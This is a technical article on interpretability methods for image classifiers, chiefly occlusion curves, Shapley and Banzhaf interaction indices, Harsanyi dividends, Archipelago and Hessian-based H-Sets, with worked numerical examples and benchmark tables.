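| Regions inserted or deleted | Additive network, insertion | Additive network, deletion | Interacting network, insertion | Interacting network, deletion |
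|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| A | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| A and B | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| A, B and C | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The two networks have identical insertion curves. For the additive network, the ranking is bad because B should come first and A last, and this mistake delays the curve's rise. For the interacting network, no other order gives a larger area under the curve, so the delay comes from the network itself.

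The deletion curves do differ, and combining them with the insertion curves gives a check for additivity. At each step, insertion shows the top-ranked group and deletion shows everything else. If the output is additive and both tests use the same fill, the two values always add up to v(all) + v(none), which is 1.00 here. In the interacting network, their sum is only 0.20 after the first step. The missing 0.80 is the interaction between A and the other two regions as a group. The check fails with the usual combination of blur for insertion and a constant colour for deletion, because the two curves then use different versions of v. Even with a shared fill, it misses any interaction that lies entirely within one of the two groups.

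It matters whether deletion removes the most or the least important pixels first. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) gives a formula for deletion that removes the least important pixels first. If deletion and insertion use the same fill, the deletion area is exactly 1 minus the insertion area, so the deletion curve adds no information to the insertion curve.

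Even the best ranking of regions can miss the best set of a given size. Møller and colleagues show that one ranking gives the best set at every size if each best set contains the next smaller one, which is always true of additive outputs. The dog classifier doesn't meet this condition. Its best single region is a paw, with a logit of 3, but its best pair is the two halves of the face, with a logit of 4. The ranking with the largest insertion area puts a paw first and the two halves next, so the halves never appear together without the paw. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) notes that a high insertion area shows only that the pixels kept along that path are sufficient for the class.

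The curve does not always rise steadily either. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) gives an example from a network that scores how well a picture matches a caption. Leaving redundant content hidden raised the score above its value for the complete input.

Similar conflicts arise when the explanation is a single set of regions instead of a ranking. Sufficiency measures how much the output falls when only that set is visible, and comprehensiveness measures how much it falls when only that set is hidden. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the two criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. In the dog example, a paw scores better than half of the face on sufficiency, because the paw alone keeps a logit of 3 and the half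 alone keeps nothing. Half of the face scores better on comprehensiveness, because hiding it lowers the logit by 4 and hiding one paw does not change it. If the output were additive and both tests used the same fill, the two criteria would always agree, so opposite rankings are evidence of an interaction.

### Confidence can jump as the visible area grows

An occlusion map is easiest to interpret when confidence changes gradually with the amount of evidence. Fonaryov and Lindenbaum (2020), in *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch*, found that confidence often changes abruptly. They used greyscale photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, and trained a separate convolutional network for each of 16 patch sizes, from 32 × 32 down to 2 × 2. Each network scored every patch of its size separately and kept the highest score for each class. They could then plot confidence in the correct class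 against patch size.

The largest drop in confidence between neighbouring sizes was greater than 0.5 in 3,492 of 5,000 test images (70%). In 3,418 images, the largest drop came at the recognition limit, between the smallest size that gave the correct class and the next size down. Average accuracy still declined smoothly because the drops came at different sizes in different images, so a smooth average can hide sudden changes in most of the images.

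They also looked for patches that gave a confidence above 0.5 while none of the nine slightly smaller patches inside them did. Each image had about 51 of these patches, or 21 after removing those that differed by a one-pixel shift. Going from one of these patches to the best smaller patch inside it lowered the confidence by 0.64 on average.

These jumps suggest that parts of a patch often work together, but they don't measure interaction directly. Softmax alone can turn a gradual change in logits into a sudden change in confidence. Small patches also lose a large share of their area at each step, with 31% removed between 12 × 12 and 10 × 10 pixels. Each size had its own network, so some of the drop may come from differences in training. The link with the recognition limit is partly arithmetic, because a class that is no longer the top choice cannot have a confidence above 0.5.

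The jumps may also be less common in harder or more varied tasks. Fonaryov and Lindenbaum tested their networks on patches that people in an earlier study could recognise, but not after a small reduction. For two such images, the networks' confidence dropped by only 0.11 on average and by 0.3 at most. Fonaryov and Lindenbaum suggest that the reduced patches still contained enough evidence because choosing among ten classes is much easier than the open-ended human task.

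If a classifier does behave this way, an occlusion map depends heavily on how close the complete picture is to a jump. Hiding any one region may do almost nothing if the picture is far above the jump. If the picture is just above it, hiding any one of several regions may cause a large drop, although none of those regions would be decisive in a picture with slightly more evidence.

### Different networks can give different maps

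An occlusion map describes one network, and another network that performs about as well may depend on different regions. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, compared six pretrained convolutional networks: VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet152, DenseNet161, EfficientNetB3 and one trained without labels using the Barlow Twins method. They kept each network fixed and trained a small module on top to predict how authentic people would find AI-generated images. For the occlusion maps, they centred black squares of 3, 17 and 65 pixels on every pixel and averaged the drops in the predicted rating.

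The correlation between the maps of different networks was close to zero on average, except for VGG-16 and VGG-19, which have very similar designs and averaged 0.35. Some individual images gave correlations above 0.5, though.

Part of the disagreement could be noise, because the occlusion maps are very detailed and came from only one trained version of each network. Re Depaolini and Hasson did not measure how well occlusion maps agree between versions of the same network, because it would have taken about two hours per image. They did measure this for LIME, and its maps correlated at 0.76 to 0.88 between versions of the same network but only weakly between different networks. Noise is therefore unlikely to explain all of the disagreement, although the versions differed only in the module on top of a shared, fixed network.

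Redundancy could also contribute to the disagreement, because small accidental differences dominate the correlation when most drops are close to zero. The study did not test this explanation. Its networks predicted ratings, so the size of the disagreement may not carry over to classifiers. A comparison of classifiers would need at least two separately trained copies of each design, to show how much agreement to expect when the design is the same.

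## Measuring the interaction between two regions

Occluding one region at a time cannot show how two regions i and j affect each other. That takes four images per pair, all with the same context S:

interaction of i and j in context S = v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)

A 7 × 7 grid has 49 regions and 1,176 pairs. Measuring every pair against the full image takes 1,226 network evaluations, with one on the complete image, 49 with one cell hidden and 1,176 with two cells hidden. Four separate evaluations per pair would total 4,704, but pairs can share the complete image and the images with one cell hidden. Starting from a blank image and revealing cells also takes 1,226 evaluations. Most of this saving disappears when each pair has its own random contexts, since 100 contexts per pair can take 470,400 evaluations.

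### Averaging over contexts

A change of context can alter the size of an interaction as well as its sign. Suppose a network gives these logits for a picture of three regions:

| Visible regions | None | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The interaction between A and B is 3 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 1 when C is hidden and 5 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 3 when C is visible. C adds nothing alone or with only one of the other regions, but it adds 2 when both are visible, an effect that requires all three regions. Both interaction values are correct, so a report of either one has to state whether C was visible.

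The Shapley interaction index is a weighted average of the interaction values across all contexts. Every context size gets the same total weight, which is divided equally among the contexts of that size. In the example, there is one context of size 0 and one of size 1, so the index is (1 + 3)/2 = 2.

On a 7 × 7 grid, 47 regions lie outside a given pair, so a context can contain from 0 to 47 regions. Each of these 48 sizes has a total weight of 1/48. The single blank context has a weight of 1/48, while about 16 trillion contexts of 23 regions share the same total. An individual nearly blank or nearly complete image therefore counts far more than an individual half-visible one.

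These weights come from the Shapley value, which is the average gain from revealing one region, again with equal weight for every context size. The index for A and B is the Shapley value of A when B is always visible, minus the Shapley value of A when B is always hidden. With B visible, revealing A adds 2 if C is hidden and 4 if C is visible, an average of 3. With B hidden, revealing A adds 1 in both cases, so the difference is again 2.

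*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) treats this index as one of a family of indices that differ only in how they weight contexts. Another, the Banzhaf interaction index, gives every context the same weight. On a 7 × 7 grid, about 96% of contexts contain between 17 and 30 of the 47 other regions, so the Banzhaf index mostly describes images with about half their regions visible. The two indices agree in the three-region example but can differ widely on a real image.

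### Estimating the average from samples

A pair has 2^47 contexts, too many to run the network on, so researchers sample them. Permutation sampling puts the regions in a random order. Whenever i and j are adjacent in that order, the regions before them serve as the context. This makes every context size equally likely, as the index requires. An order of 49 regions has only 48 adjacent pairs, so it updates 48 of the 1,176 estimates, and it takes 98 runs of the network. Sampling about 100 contexts for every pair therefore takes roughly 2,450 orders and 240,000 runs.

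*SHAP-IQ* (2023) uses every model run to estimate the interaction for every pair of regions. It samples sets of visible regions directly. For each pair, it averages the model's outputs, with a plus sign if both regions or neither are visible and a minus sign if exactly one is. It weights each output to correct for how often the sampling picks sets of that size. If the budget allows, it evaluates all the smallest and largest sets before sampling the rest. It also keeps a running variance, which measures how uncertain each estimate is.

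The drawback is that the four terms no longer come from the same context, so the estimate relies on large outputs from unrelated pictures cancelling one another. Thies and colleagues prove an upper bound on the variance that grows with the square of the largest output. For pairs, the bound also grows in proportion to the number of regions, while for single regions it grows only with the logarithm of that number. Moving from 7 × 7 to 14 × 14 cells could therefore require about four times as many runs for the same precision.

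*KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024) described SVARM-IQ, which sorts the sampled sets into groups and averages within each group, as the most accurate estimator of the Shapley interaction index in tests up to then. ProxySHAP, a newer method from Thies and colleagues, fits an ensemble of decision trees to the sampled outputs and calculates the trees' interactions exactly. Across 54 datasets, including images, tables and text, it had lower errors than KernelSHAP-IQ and another tree-based method, with both few and many sampled sets.

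The trees may have interactions that the network lacks. ProxySHAP has an optional second step that estimates the interactions in the part of the network's output that the trees failed to reproduce. For pairs, this step helps in small problems, but its sampling noise grows with the number of regions. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly below 30 regions, and a 7 × 7 grid has 49. Without the correction, a useful check is how well the trees predict the network's output on masked images they were not fitted to.

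### Keeping the context sizes apart

An average of 2 could come from contexts that all give 2, or from small contexts that give 1 and large ones that give 3. The multi-order interaction separates these cases. Its value at order m is the average of the four-term difference over all contexts of exactly m regions. In the example, A and B have an interaction of 1 at order 0 and 3 at order 1. The mean over all orders is the Shapley interaction index. ("Order" has a second meaning in this literature, where SHAP-IQ and others use it for the number of regions that interact. Here that number is always two.)

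*Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) uses these quantities to split the network's output for the complete picture into v(none), plus what each region adds to a blank picture, plus a weighted sum of every pair's interactions at every order. With n regions, the weight at order m is 2(n − 1 − m)/[n(n − 1)], so for three regions the weights are 2/3 at order 0 and 1/3 at order 1. The pair A and B contributes 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 3 = 5/3. Each of the two pairs that include C has an interaction of 0 at order 0 and 2 at order 1, and contributes 2/3. The three pairs contribute 3 in total, and the separate gains of A, B and C add 1 + 1 + 0, which gives the full logit of 5.

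The weights fall steadily as the context grows. With 256 regions, an interaction at order 0 contributes 255 times as much to this sum as one of equal size at the highest order.

### The interaction bottleneck

In the same study, published at ICLR 2022, Deng and colleagues examined which context sizes have the strongest interactions. They tested AlexNet, VGG-16 and four ResNets, trained on ImageNet and two datasets of smaller images, Tiny-ImageNet and CIFAR-10. They split each image into 16 × 16 patches, filled the hidden patches with the average pixel value, and used the log-odds of the correct class as the output.

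For each network, they took 50 correctly classified images and 200 pairs of patches per image. They chose patches within two patches of each other because neighbouring patches usually interact more strongly. They measured each pair at 13 context sizes, using 100 random contexts per size except for the smallest and largest, which have only one context each. This takes about 44 million runs per network.

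Their strength measure has three steps:

1. Average the four-term difference over the contexts of one size, separately for each pair.
2. Drop the sign of that average, then average over pairs and images.
3. Divide by the mean over all context sizes, so that 1 stands for average strength.

The resulting curves were U-shaped, with interaction strength usually high when less than 10% or more than 90% of the patches were visible and low when about half were. Deng and colleagues called the dip a representation bottleneck. Because of the third step, the curves can be used to compare interaction strength across context sizes within one network, but not between networks.

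Deng and colleagues extended the study in December 2025 and found the same pattern in GoogLeNet, five vision transformers, and networks for text and three-dimensional shapes. It appeared by about the tenth pass through the training data and persisted to the end of training. The pattern therefore looks general, but the two studies share authors and a measure, so the extension is not an independent replication.

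### The explanation from training

Training adjusts each weight according to the gradient, here the rate at which the output changes with that weight. Since the output is a sum of interactions at different orders, the adjustment splits into parts in the same way. The part for order m is an average over all contexts of that size. If the gradients from different contexts are independent and centred on zero, they largely cancel in the average, and the more contexts there are, the more they cancel. Half-visible pictures have the most contexts, so the middle orders receive the weakest training signal. Deng and colleagues derive a strength proportional to

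(n − 1 − m) / √(number of contexts of size m)

With ten regions, this value falls from 1 at order 0 to about 0.06 at order 5, then rises to 0.11 at order 8. The rise is smaller than the fall because the factor in front shrinks as the order increases.

The formula is very inaccurate for the study's 256 patches. At order 13, where only 5% of the patches are visible, it predicts about 2 × 10^−11 of the strength at order 0, whereas the measured curves were still high. Deng and colleagues therefore used fewer regions in the formula, arguing that a network's features are highly redundant. The adjusted curves matched the measurements well, but this only weakly supports the theory because the adjustment also determines the depth and steepness of the predicted dip.

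The independence assumption is also doubtful, because two contexts of 128 patches usually share about half their patches and the same weights process both. The 2025 extension describes the middle orders as having a large gradient variance, but in its proof the gradient from a single context has the same variance at every order. The middle orders are weaker in the formula because of the cancellation.

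### Networks trained to favour one context size

If the dip comes from training, a different training objective should be able to move it. Deng and colleagues built one from pairs of masked images. Suppose one image shows 30% of the patches and the other shows 70%. If the logit were additive and started at zero, the second image's logit would on average be 7/3 times the first's. Subtracting 7/3 times the first logit from the second therefore removes the additive part and leaves a signal made of interactions. One extra training term rewards correct classification from this signal, and another penalises confident predictions from it.

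They trained three variants of AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19. The low-order variant suppressed interactions in contexts containing more than 70% of the patches, the middle-order variant encouraged those in contexts containing between 30% and 70%, and the high-order variant suppressed those in contexts containing less than 50%. The curves moved as intended, and those of the middle-order networks peaked where those of ordinary networks dip. Training took about two to three times as long as ordinary training.

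The table gives results for VGG-16, with accuracies from the original study and losses from the 2025 extension. A lower training loss means a closer fit to the training images, and the loss gap is the difference between test and training loss.

| VGG-16 variant | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 training loss | CIFAR-10 loss gap | Tiny-ImageNet accuracy | Tiny-ImageNet training loss | Tiny-ImageNet loss gap |
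|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-order | 89.99% | 0.059 | 0.396 | 55.60% | 0.226 | 1.75 |
| Ordinary | 90.50% | 0.002 | 0.507 | 56.16% | 0.006 | 2.98 |
| High-order | 90.84% | 0.002 | 0.614 | 55.36% | 0.011 | 3.35 |

The accuracies hardly differ, and the middle-order variant's were close too, at 90.29% and 55.84%. AlexNet's accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet varied more, from 53.88% for the middle-order variant to 58.68% for the low-order one. A network can therefore classify about as well without the usual U-shaped curve.

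Deng and colleagues conclude that low-order networks generalise better and high-order networks fit the training data better. The loss gaps are consistent with the first claim, but the low-order networks gain little test accuracy because they fit the training images less closely. The second claim holds only when high-order networks are compared with low-order ones. The high-order VGG-16 fitted CIFAR-10 as well as an ordinarily trained VGG-16 did, and fitted Tiny-ImageNet slightly worse.

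High-order networks depended more on the layout of the picture. Their accuracy was much higher when the visible patches formed one block in the centre than when the same number were scattered. The result was similar when the block was in a random position, which suggests the difference was not just due to the centre often containing the object. Low-order networks showed little difference on CIFAR-10, and on Tiny-ImageNet they did better with scattered patches.

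The claim that low-order networks better resist adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input designed to cause a mistake, comes from experiments on networks that classify rows of tables. On census data, a five-layer network's accuracy under attack was 42.40% in its low-order form, 38.22% with ordinary training, 15.93% in middle-order form and 7.31% in high-order form. The ranking might not be the same for image classifiers.

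### Network, mask or average?

Measuring the trained variants with the same patches, fill and averaging produced other shapes, so the method does not give a U-shaped curve for every network. But all three variants were trained on partly masked images and may have adapted to the fill. That could change the curve even if the way they combine parts of an object did not change.

The fill may contribute to the dip. Hiding half of the patches at random turns the image into a scatter of small squares, and Jain and colleagues found that such patterns quickly push convolutional networks towards unrelated classes. If the network no longer recognises anything, changing two more patches may have little effect. False interactions from borders probably do not cause the dip. If each pixel of border lowers the logit by a fixed amount, two neighbouring cells get the same false interaction in every context,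 which raises the whole curve and makes a dip look shallower.

Averaging alone could also create a U. Suppose a pair's interaction is +1 or −1 at random in every context. At order 0 there is only one context, so the strength is 1. At middle orders, the average of 100 sampled contexts typically has a magnitude of only 0.08. The curve would dip deeply even though the interaction is equally strong in every context. However, if the signs were completely random, the strength would collapse as soon as there were many contexts, whereas the measured curves stay high until about 10% of the patches are visible. Interactions in similar contexts must therefore be partly consistent.

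A better test would average the absolute values of the interactions over contexts and plot that curve beside the original. This needs no extra runs, because the four outputs for each context already exist. If the dip disappears, the interactions in half-visible pictures are strong but inconsistent in sign, whereas if it remains, they are weaker there. Repeating the measurement with a second fill, and on a network with random weights, would help to separate the effects of masking and training. Until then, the curves support only the claim that a pair's average interaction is weakest in half-visible pictures when mean colour fills the rest, which is narrower than the word "bottleneck" suggests.

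### PredDiff

Another way to handle the problem of fills is to average over many of them. *PredDiff* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2021) replaces a hidden region with several samples of plausible content from a generative model, runs the classifier on each resulting image, and averages the class confidences. It then compares the logarithm of this average with the logarithm of the original confidence.

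Suppose the original confidence is 0.80. Three of four samples contain another wheel and leave the confidence at 0.80, while the fourth contains plain road and lowers it to 0.20. The average is 0.65, and the region's effect is log2(0.80/0.65), or about 0.30 bits. A single sample would have given either 0 or 2 bits.

For a pair, the method uses the same four terms as before, always in the context of the full image:

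interaction = log2 p(original) − log2 p(A replaced) − log2 p(B replaced) + log2 p(both replaced)

Blücher and colleagues call this the shielded joint effect. They also define a raw joint effect, the excess loss from hiding both regions, which has the opposite sign.

Ordinary inpainting can rebuild one half of an object from the other. To avoid this, PredDiff generates the content for A from the parts of the picture outside both regions, even when B is visible. When it replaces both regions, it takes A's content from one sample and B's from another, so that a match between the two generated parts cannot appear as an interaction. Some of the resulting pictures are slightly inconsistent, because content generated without using B may not fit beside it.

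Blücher and colleagues define two regions as non-interacting if their contents are independent given the class and the rest of the image. They chose log-probabilities because, with the sampling just described, the interaction between such regions is zero for log-probabilities but generally not for plain probabilities or log-odds. A network can meet this definition without having additive logits, and vice versa. The definition also requires the confidences to behave like true probabilities, so the researchers first rescale all the logits by one constant.

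The number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of pairs and samples. But the content for A depends on which region it is paired with, so pairs can no longer share their single-region images. On a 7 × 7 grid with ten samples, measuring all pairs takes 35,281 runs instead of 1,226. PredDiff still needs far fewer runs than an exact Shapley interaction index, mainly because it measures the interaction in only one context. In the three-region example, an equivalent measurement would find only the interaction of 3.

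### The least core and distracting regions

Averaging over contexts can also misrepresent the effect of a single region. In *Seeing Through Distractions*, Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026) study "contextual distractors", regions that lower the class's logit when added to the rest of the image. Such a region may still raise the logit when little else is visible, so its Shapley value can be positive.

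They propose the least core, another idea from game theory, as an alternative. It divides the output for the whole image among the regions so that every set of regions receives at least the output it produces alone. Often no such division exists, so the method allows each set to fall short by up to the same amount and makes that amount as small as possible.

For example, take two parts of an object, P and Q, and a logo D. The logit is 0 for a blank picture, 4 for either part alone, 9 for both parts, 1 for the logo alone, 5 for the logo with one part, and 8 for all three. The logo adds 1 to a blank picture or a single part, but subtracts 1 when both parts are visible. Its Shapley value is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. In the least core, the smallest possible shortfall is 1, and only one division achieves it, giving 4 to each part and 0 to the logo. This stricter method gives the logo no credit,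 but it does not show that the logo lowers the logit in the complete picture.

The reason is that the interaction between the logo and Q changes from 5 − 1 − 4 + 0 = 0 on a blank picture to 8 − 5 − 9 + 4 = −2 when P is visible.

Nagarajan and colleagues tested the idea on a ResNet-50 trained to recognise dogs, cats and birds. They added a red marker to every dog picture, 30% of cat pictures and no bird pictures. For cats, the marker raised the "cat" logit when little else was visible and lowered it when the evidence for a cat was already strong. On an 8 × 8 grid, the marker received more credit under the Shapley value than under the least core for most of 100 cat images.

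The study then looked for natural distractors in ImageNet photographs and analysed 354 for ResNet-50 and 108 for a vision transformer. In one photograph of a stove, adding the fire to a large part of the picture lowered the "stove" logit from 9.00 to 7.80. The fire's Shapley value was 3.60, and its least-core value was 0.85. For a flag on a flagpole, the logit fell from 9.87 to 7.05, and the two values were 3.76 and 1.77. Both methods therefore gave positive credit to a region that lowered the score in these contexts. The study kept only regions whose effect changed from positive to negative as the context grew stronger, so its counts do not show how common such regions are.

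The least core is also hard to calculate, because it sets one condition for every possible set of regions. Researchers have to sample the conditions, and Nagarajan and colleagues warn that sampling can make harmful regions harder to find. Several divisions of the credit may satisfy the conditions, so the heatmap depends on the rule for choosing among them. For the natural photographs, Nagarajan and colleagues chose the division with the smallest sum of squares, which spreads the credit as evenly as the conditions allow.

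## From pairs to groups of three or more regions

Pairwise interactions cannot always account for the logit of a whole picture. In the three-region example, the effects of A and B and their interaction, measured on a blank picture, add up to only 3. The full logit is 5, and the remaining 2 appears only when all three regions are present.

### The Harsanyi dividend

The Harsanyi dividend, another idea from cooperative game theory, is the part of a group's output that is left after subtracting what all its smaller groups contribute. The calculation starts from v(none), which is 0 here, and works up from single regions:

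| Group | Logit | Contributed by smaller groups | Dividend |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B | 3 | 1 + 1 | 1 |
| A, C | 1 | 1 + 0 | 0 |
| B, C | 1 | 1 + 0 | 0 |
| A, B, C | 5 | 1 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 0 | 2 |

The dividends add up to 5, the full logit. They always add up to the output (once v(none) is included), because the last dividend is whatever the others leave over. The same dividend also comes directly from the outputs, with signs that alternate by group size:

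dividend of A, B and C = v(ABC) − v(AB) − v(AC) − v(BC) + v(A) + v(B) + v(C) − v(none)

The dividend of a pair is its four-term interaction on a blank picture. For three regions, the dividend is the change in a pair's interaction when the third region becomes visible. A and B have an interaction of 1 when C is hidden and 3 when C is visible, so the triple's dividend is 2. The Shapley interaction index of A and B averages those two interactions, so it equals the pair's dividend plus half of the triple's.

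The sign of a dividend is harder to interpret in larger groups. Suppose a picture has three goldfish, any one of which is enough to raise the confidence from 0.05 to 0.90. Each fish has a dividend of 0.85, each pair has −0.85, and the three together have +0.85. The triple's dividend is positive even though the fish are entirely redundant, because the pair dividends cancel the single-fish dividends and leave the triple's to account for the whole increase. Li and Zhang's OR interactions would describe the same picture with a single term of 0.85.

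An October 2026 experiment in *Do ResNets Route?* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows why the subtraction matters. It applied the same decomposition to the internal parts of a network instead of to image regions. Each block of a ResNet adds the output of a small branch of layers to a shortcut that carries the block's input forward. The experiment switched these branches on and off in every combination, which gives 256 masks for the eight branches of ResNet-18 and 65,536 for the sixteen of ResNet-34.

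Adding up the logits from all the masks failed to reproduce the full network's output, because each masked output already includes the effects of the smaller groups inside it. In the three-region example, the eight logits sum to 12 and average 1.5, but the full network's logit is 5. In ResNet-18, the sum was about 79 times too large, and its top class matched the network's in only 0.6% of images. Averaging corrected the size but left the match rate at 0.6%. Adding up the dividends reproduced the logits almost exactly. This follows from how dividends are defined, so it tests the code but provides no evidence about the network.

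The sizes of the dividends are more informative. The squared dividends were concentrated in groups of about five branches in ResNet-18 and ten in ResNet-34. In ResNet-18, groups of up to three branches accounted for only about 14% of the sum of squares. If image regions behaved the same way, an analysis that stopped at pairs or triples would omit a great deal. But regions may behave differently from branches, and large dividends in large groups need not mean that the network follows a complicated rule, since the "any one fish" rule gives every group a dividend of the same size.

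### Too many groups to test

Calculating every dividend for the 49 regions of a 7 × 7 grid takes 2^49, or about 563 trillion, runs of the classifier. At 1,000 images per second, that would take roughly 18,000 years. Calculating only the dividends of up to three regions takes 19,650 runs, and going up to five regions takes about 2.1 million. If a researcher already suspects ten particular regions, 1,024 runs give every dividend among them with all other regions blanked out. However, errors in the outputs accumulate. If each output is off by about 0.01, independently of the rest, the dividend of all ten regions is typically off by about 0.32.

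Most methods therefore build large groups from small ones, relying on the fact that if a group interacts, every smaller group inside it does too. This holds under the definition used in *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020), where a group interacts if the output cannot be split into a sum of functions that each leave out one member. *Explaining Local, Global, And Higher-Order Interactions In Deep Learning* (Lerman, Venuto and colleagues) saves time by extending only the strongest groups of each size.

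However, the smaller groups may interact only in some contexts. A and C have an interaction of 0 on a blank picture and 2 when B is visible. A search that tested pairs only on a blank picture would discard the pair A and C, and might never test the triple.

Archipelago, the method of Tsang and colleagues, tests each pair of regions in two contexts, the blank picture and the complete one. It squares the four-term difference in each context and averages the two squares. In the three-region example, A and B score (1 + 9)/2 = 5, while the other two pairs each score (0 + 4)/2 = 2. The method then keeps the highest-scoring pairs and merges any that share a region. Testing all pairs of 49 regions takes 2,452 runs of the classifier.

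Each merged group receives the score v(group) − v(none), the gain from showing it alone. If the researcher keeps only the pair A and B, that group scores 3 and C scores 0, which together fall 2 short of the full logit. If the researcher keeps all three pairs, they merge into one group that scores 5. The result therefore depends on how many pairs are kept. Squaring also removes the sign, so two redundant goldfish and two halves of one object can get the same group score.

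Two contexts may be too few. On 100 ImageNet photographs and the network ResNet152, adding the blank picture as a second context alongside the complete picture changed the top-ranked pairs considerably, while adding a third, random context changed them much less. Tsang and colleagues take this as support for using only two contexts. The third context could also have had little effect because the squared differences in one of the first two are large enough to dominate the average.

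In another test, they compared the scores with human labels of which segments belonged to the predicted class. Using only the highest and lowest 10% of scores, Archipelago separated the two kinds of segment with an AUC of 0.919, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.530 for the Shapley interaction index. The comparison is a little unfair, because the index measures how regions depend on one another, while the labels record only where the object is.

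### Finding groups with second derivatives

Another approach uses the Hessian to find interactions between single pixels without hiding anything. The Hessian is a table with one second derivative for each pair of input values. Each entry measures how fast the effect of changing one value changes as the other changes. For small changes, it equals the four-term difference divided by the product of the two changes, so it is zero for an additive output. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so its Hessian has about 22.7 billion entries. However, software can calculate one row, which pairs one value with all the others, using a few times the computation needed for an ordinary gradient.

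Whether an entry has the same sign as the interaction depends on how the two pixels differ from the fill. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) multiplies each second derivative by both pixels' differences from a baseline image. If one pixel is brighter than the fill and the other darker, the product of their differences is negative, so a positive entry corresponds to a negative interaction.

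Second derivatives also miss interactions in networks of rectified units. The logits of these networks are piecewise linear, so near almost any image the gradient is constant and every second derivative is zero. For example, when the earlier unit with a bias of −10 receives 6 from A and 6 from B, its output is 2 and the interaction is +2. But close to that image, the output is the sum of the inputs minus 10, so the Hessian entry is 0.

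Using class confidence avoids the zeros but measures something different. Lerman and colleagues rely on softmax to provide the higher derivatives in classifiers. In a network of rectified units, those derivatives come entirely from the curvature of softmax, so they would appear even if every logit were additive.

The usual fix is to round off the corner of each rectified unit. Janizek and colleagues keep the trained weights but replace max(0, z) with SoftPlus, (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βz)), where a larger β gives a sharper corner. For the unit above, where z is 2, the second derivative is about 0.105 with β = 1 and 0.00000002 with β = 10. Whether the method finds an interaction can therefore depend on β.

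Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023) argue in *SmoothHess* that smoothing every internal unit affects the output unevenly. They instead average the network's output over copies of the image with random noise added, and estimate the second derivatives of that average from gradients alone. In a toy network where the correct average was 2.5, their method recovered it at nearly every noise level, while SoftPlus did so only within a narrow range of β.

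Smoothing does not solve saturation. Janizek and colleagues describe a network whose output is high when exactly one of two inputs is on. With both on, the output is low and flat, so the Hessian there is zero despite a strong negative interaction. They recover the interaction by averaging the second derivatives along a path from the baseline to the image. The two goldfish are a similar case, because when either fish is enough on its own, the output is flat around the complete image.

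Yan and colleagues prove an identity that explains the gap between the two measures. When applied to regions, it equates a pair's dividend with the average second derivative over every combination of fading the two regions in from the fill, with everything else hidden. A Hessian at the complete picture covers only the combination where both regions are fully faded in, and it is computed with everything else visible.

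### H-Sets

Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026), in *H-Sets*, use second derivatives to find groups of pixels and then score the groups in a separate stage. The method, from April 2026, works as follows:

1. Divide the image with the Segment Anything Model, a general segmentation network.
2. Rank the pixels with Integrated Gradients, which averages each pixel's gradient along a path from a baseline to the image and multiplies it by the pixel's change. The highest-ranked pixel that lies in a segment becomes the seed.
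3. Smooth the rectified units, calculate the seed's row of the Hessian, and add every pixel whose entry exceeds 0.5.
4. If the group is still too small, repeat from the pixels just added. Stop at 2,000 pixels for ImageNet, or 3,000 for CUB, a collection of bird photographs.
5. Remove the seed's segment from the list and start again elsewhere, until there are five groups.
6. Score each group by drawing random subsets of its pixels. For each subset, move all its pixels together from the baseline towards the image, and measure how steeply the logit changes in that direction. Average the size of this slope along the path, then add up the results for all the subsets.

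Two details matter for reproducing this method. According to the description, pixels merge preferentially within a segment, but the printed algorithm uses segments only to choose the seeds. The formula given as a smooth replacement for the rectified linear unit levels off at 1 for large inputs, so it approximates the unit's slope rather than its output.

If the formula gives the slope, the second derivative is large only near the unit's threshold. With the smoothing setting used in the paper's plots, it is about 32 at the threshold and about 0.0001 when the input is 2 above the threshold. A cutoff of 0.5 may then mostly select pixels that feed units close to switching on or off.

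### How H-Sets performed

Mehrotra and colleagues tested VGG16, ResNet101, DenseNet121 and MobileNetV3 on 1,000 correctly classified images. Their main metric, ROAD, replaces the highest-ranked pixels with noisy values estimated from their neighbours and measures how far performance falls, with a larger fall being better. The comparison included Archipelago and MoXI, which builds one group by adding one patch at a time. An appendix added Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT, which scores pixels individually.

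| Network (ImageNet) | Integrated Gradients | DeepLIFT | Archipelago | MoXI | H-Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| ResNet101 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

H-Sets beat Archipelago and MoXI on every network, but DeepLIFT, which does not consider interactions, beat H-Sets on VGG16 and DenseNet121. On the bird photographs, H-Sets scored highest on all four networks, from 0.60 to 0.65, with Integrated Gradients close behind at 0.56 to 0.61. H-Sets took 16 to 46 seconds per ImageNet photograph, compared with 8 to 14 for Archipelago, 10 to 21 for MoXI and less than 0.3 for Integrated Gradients.

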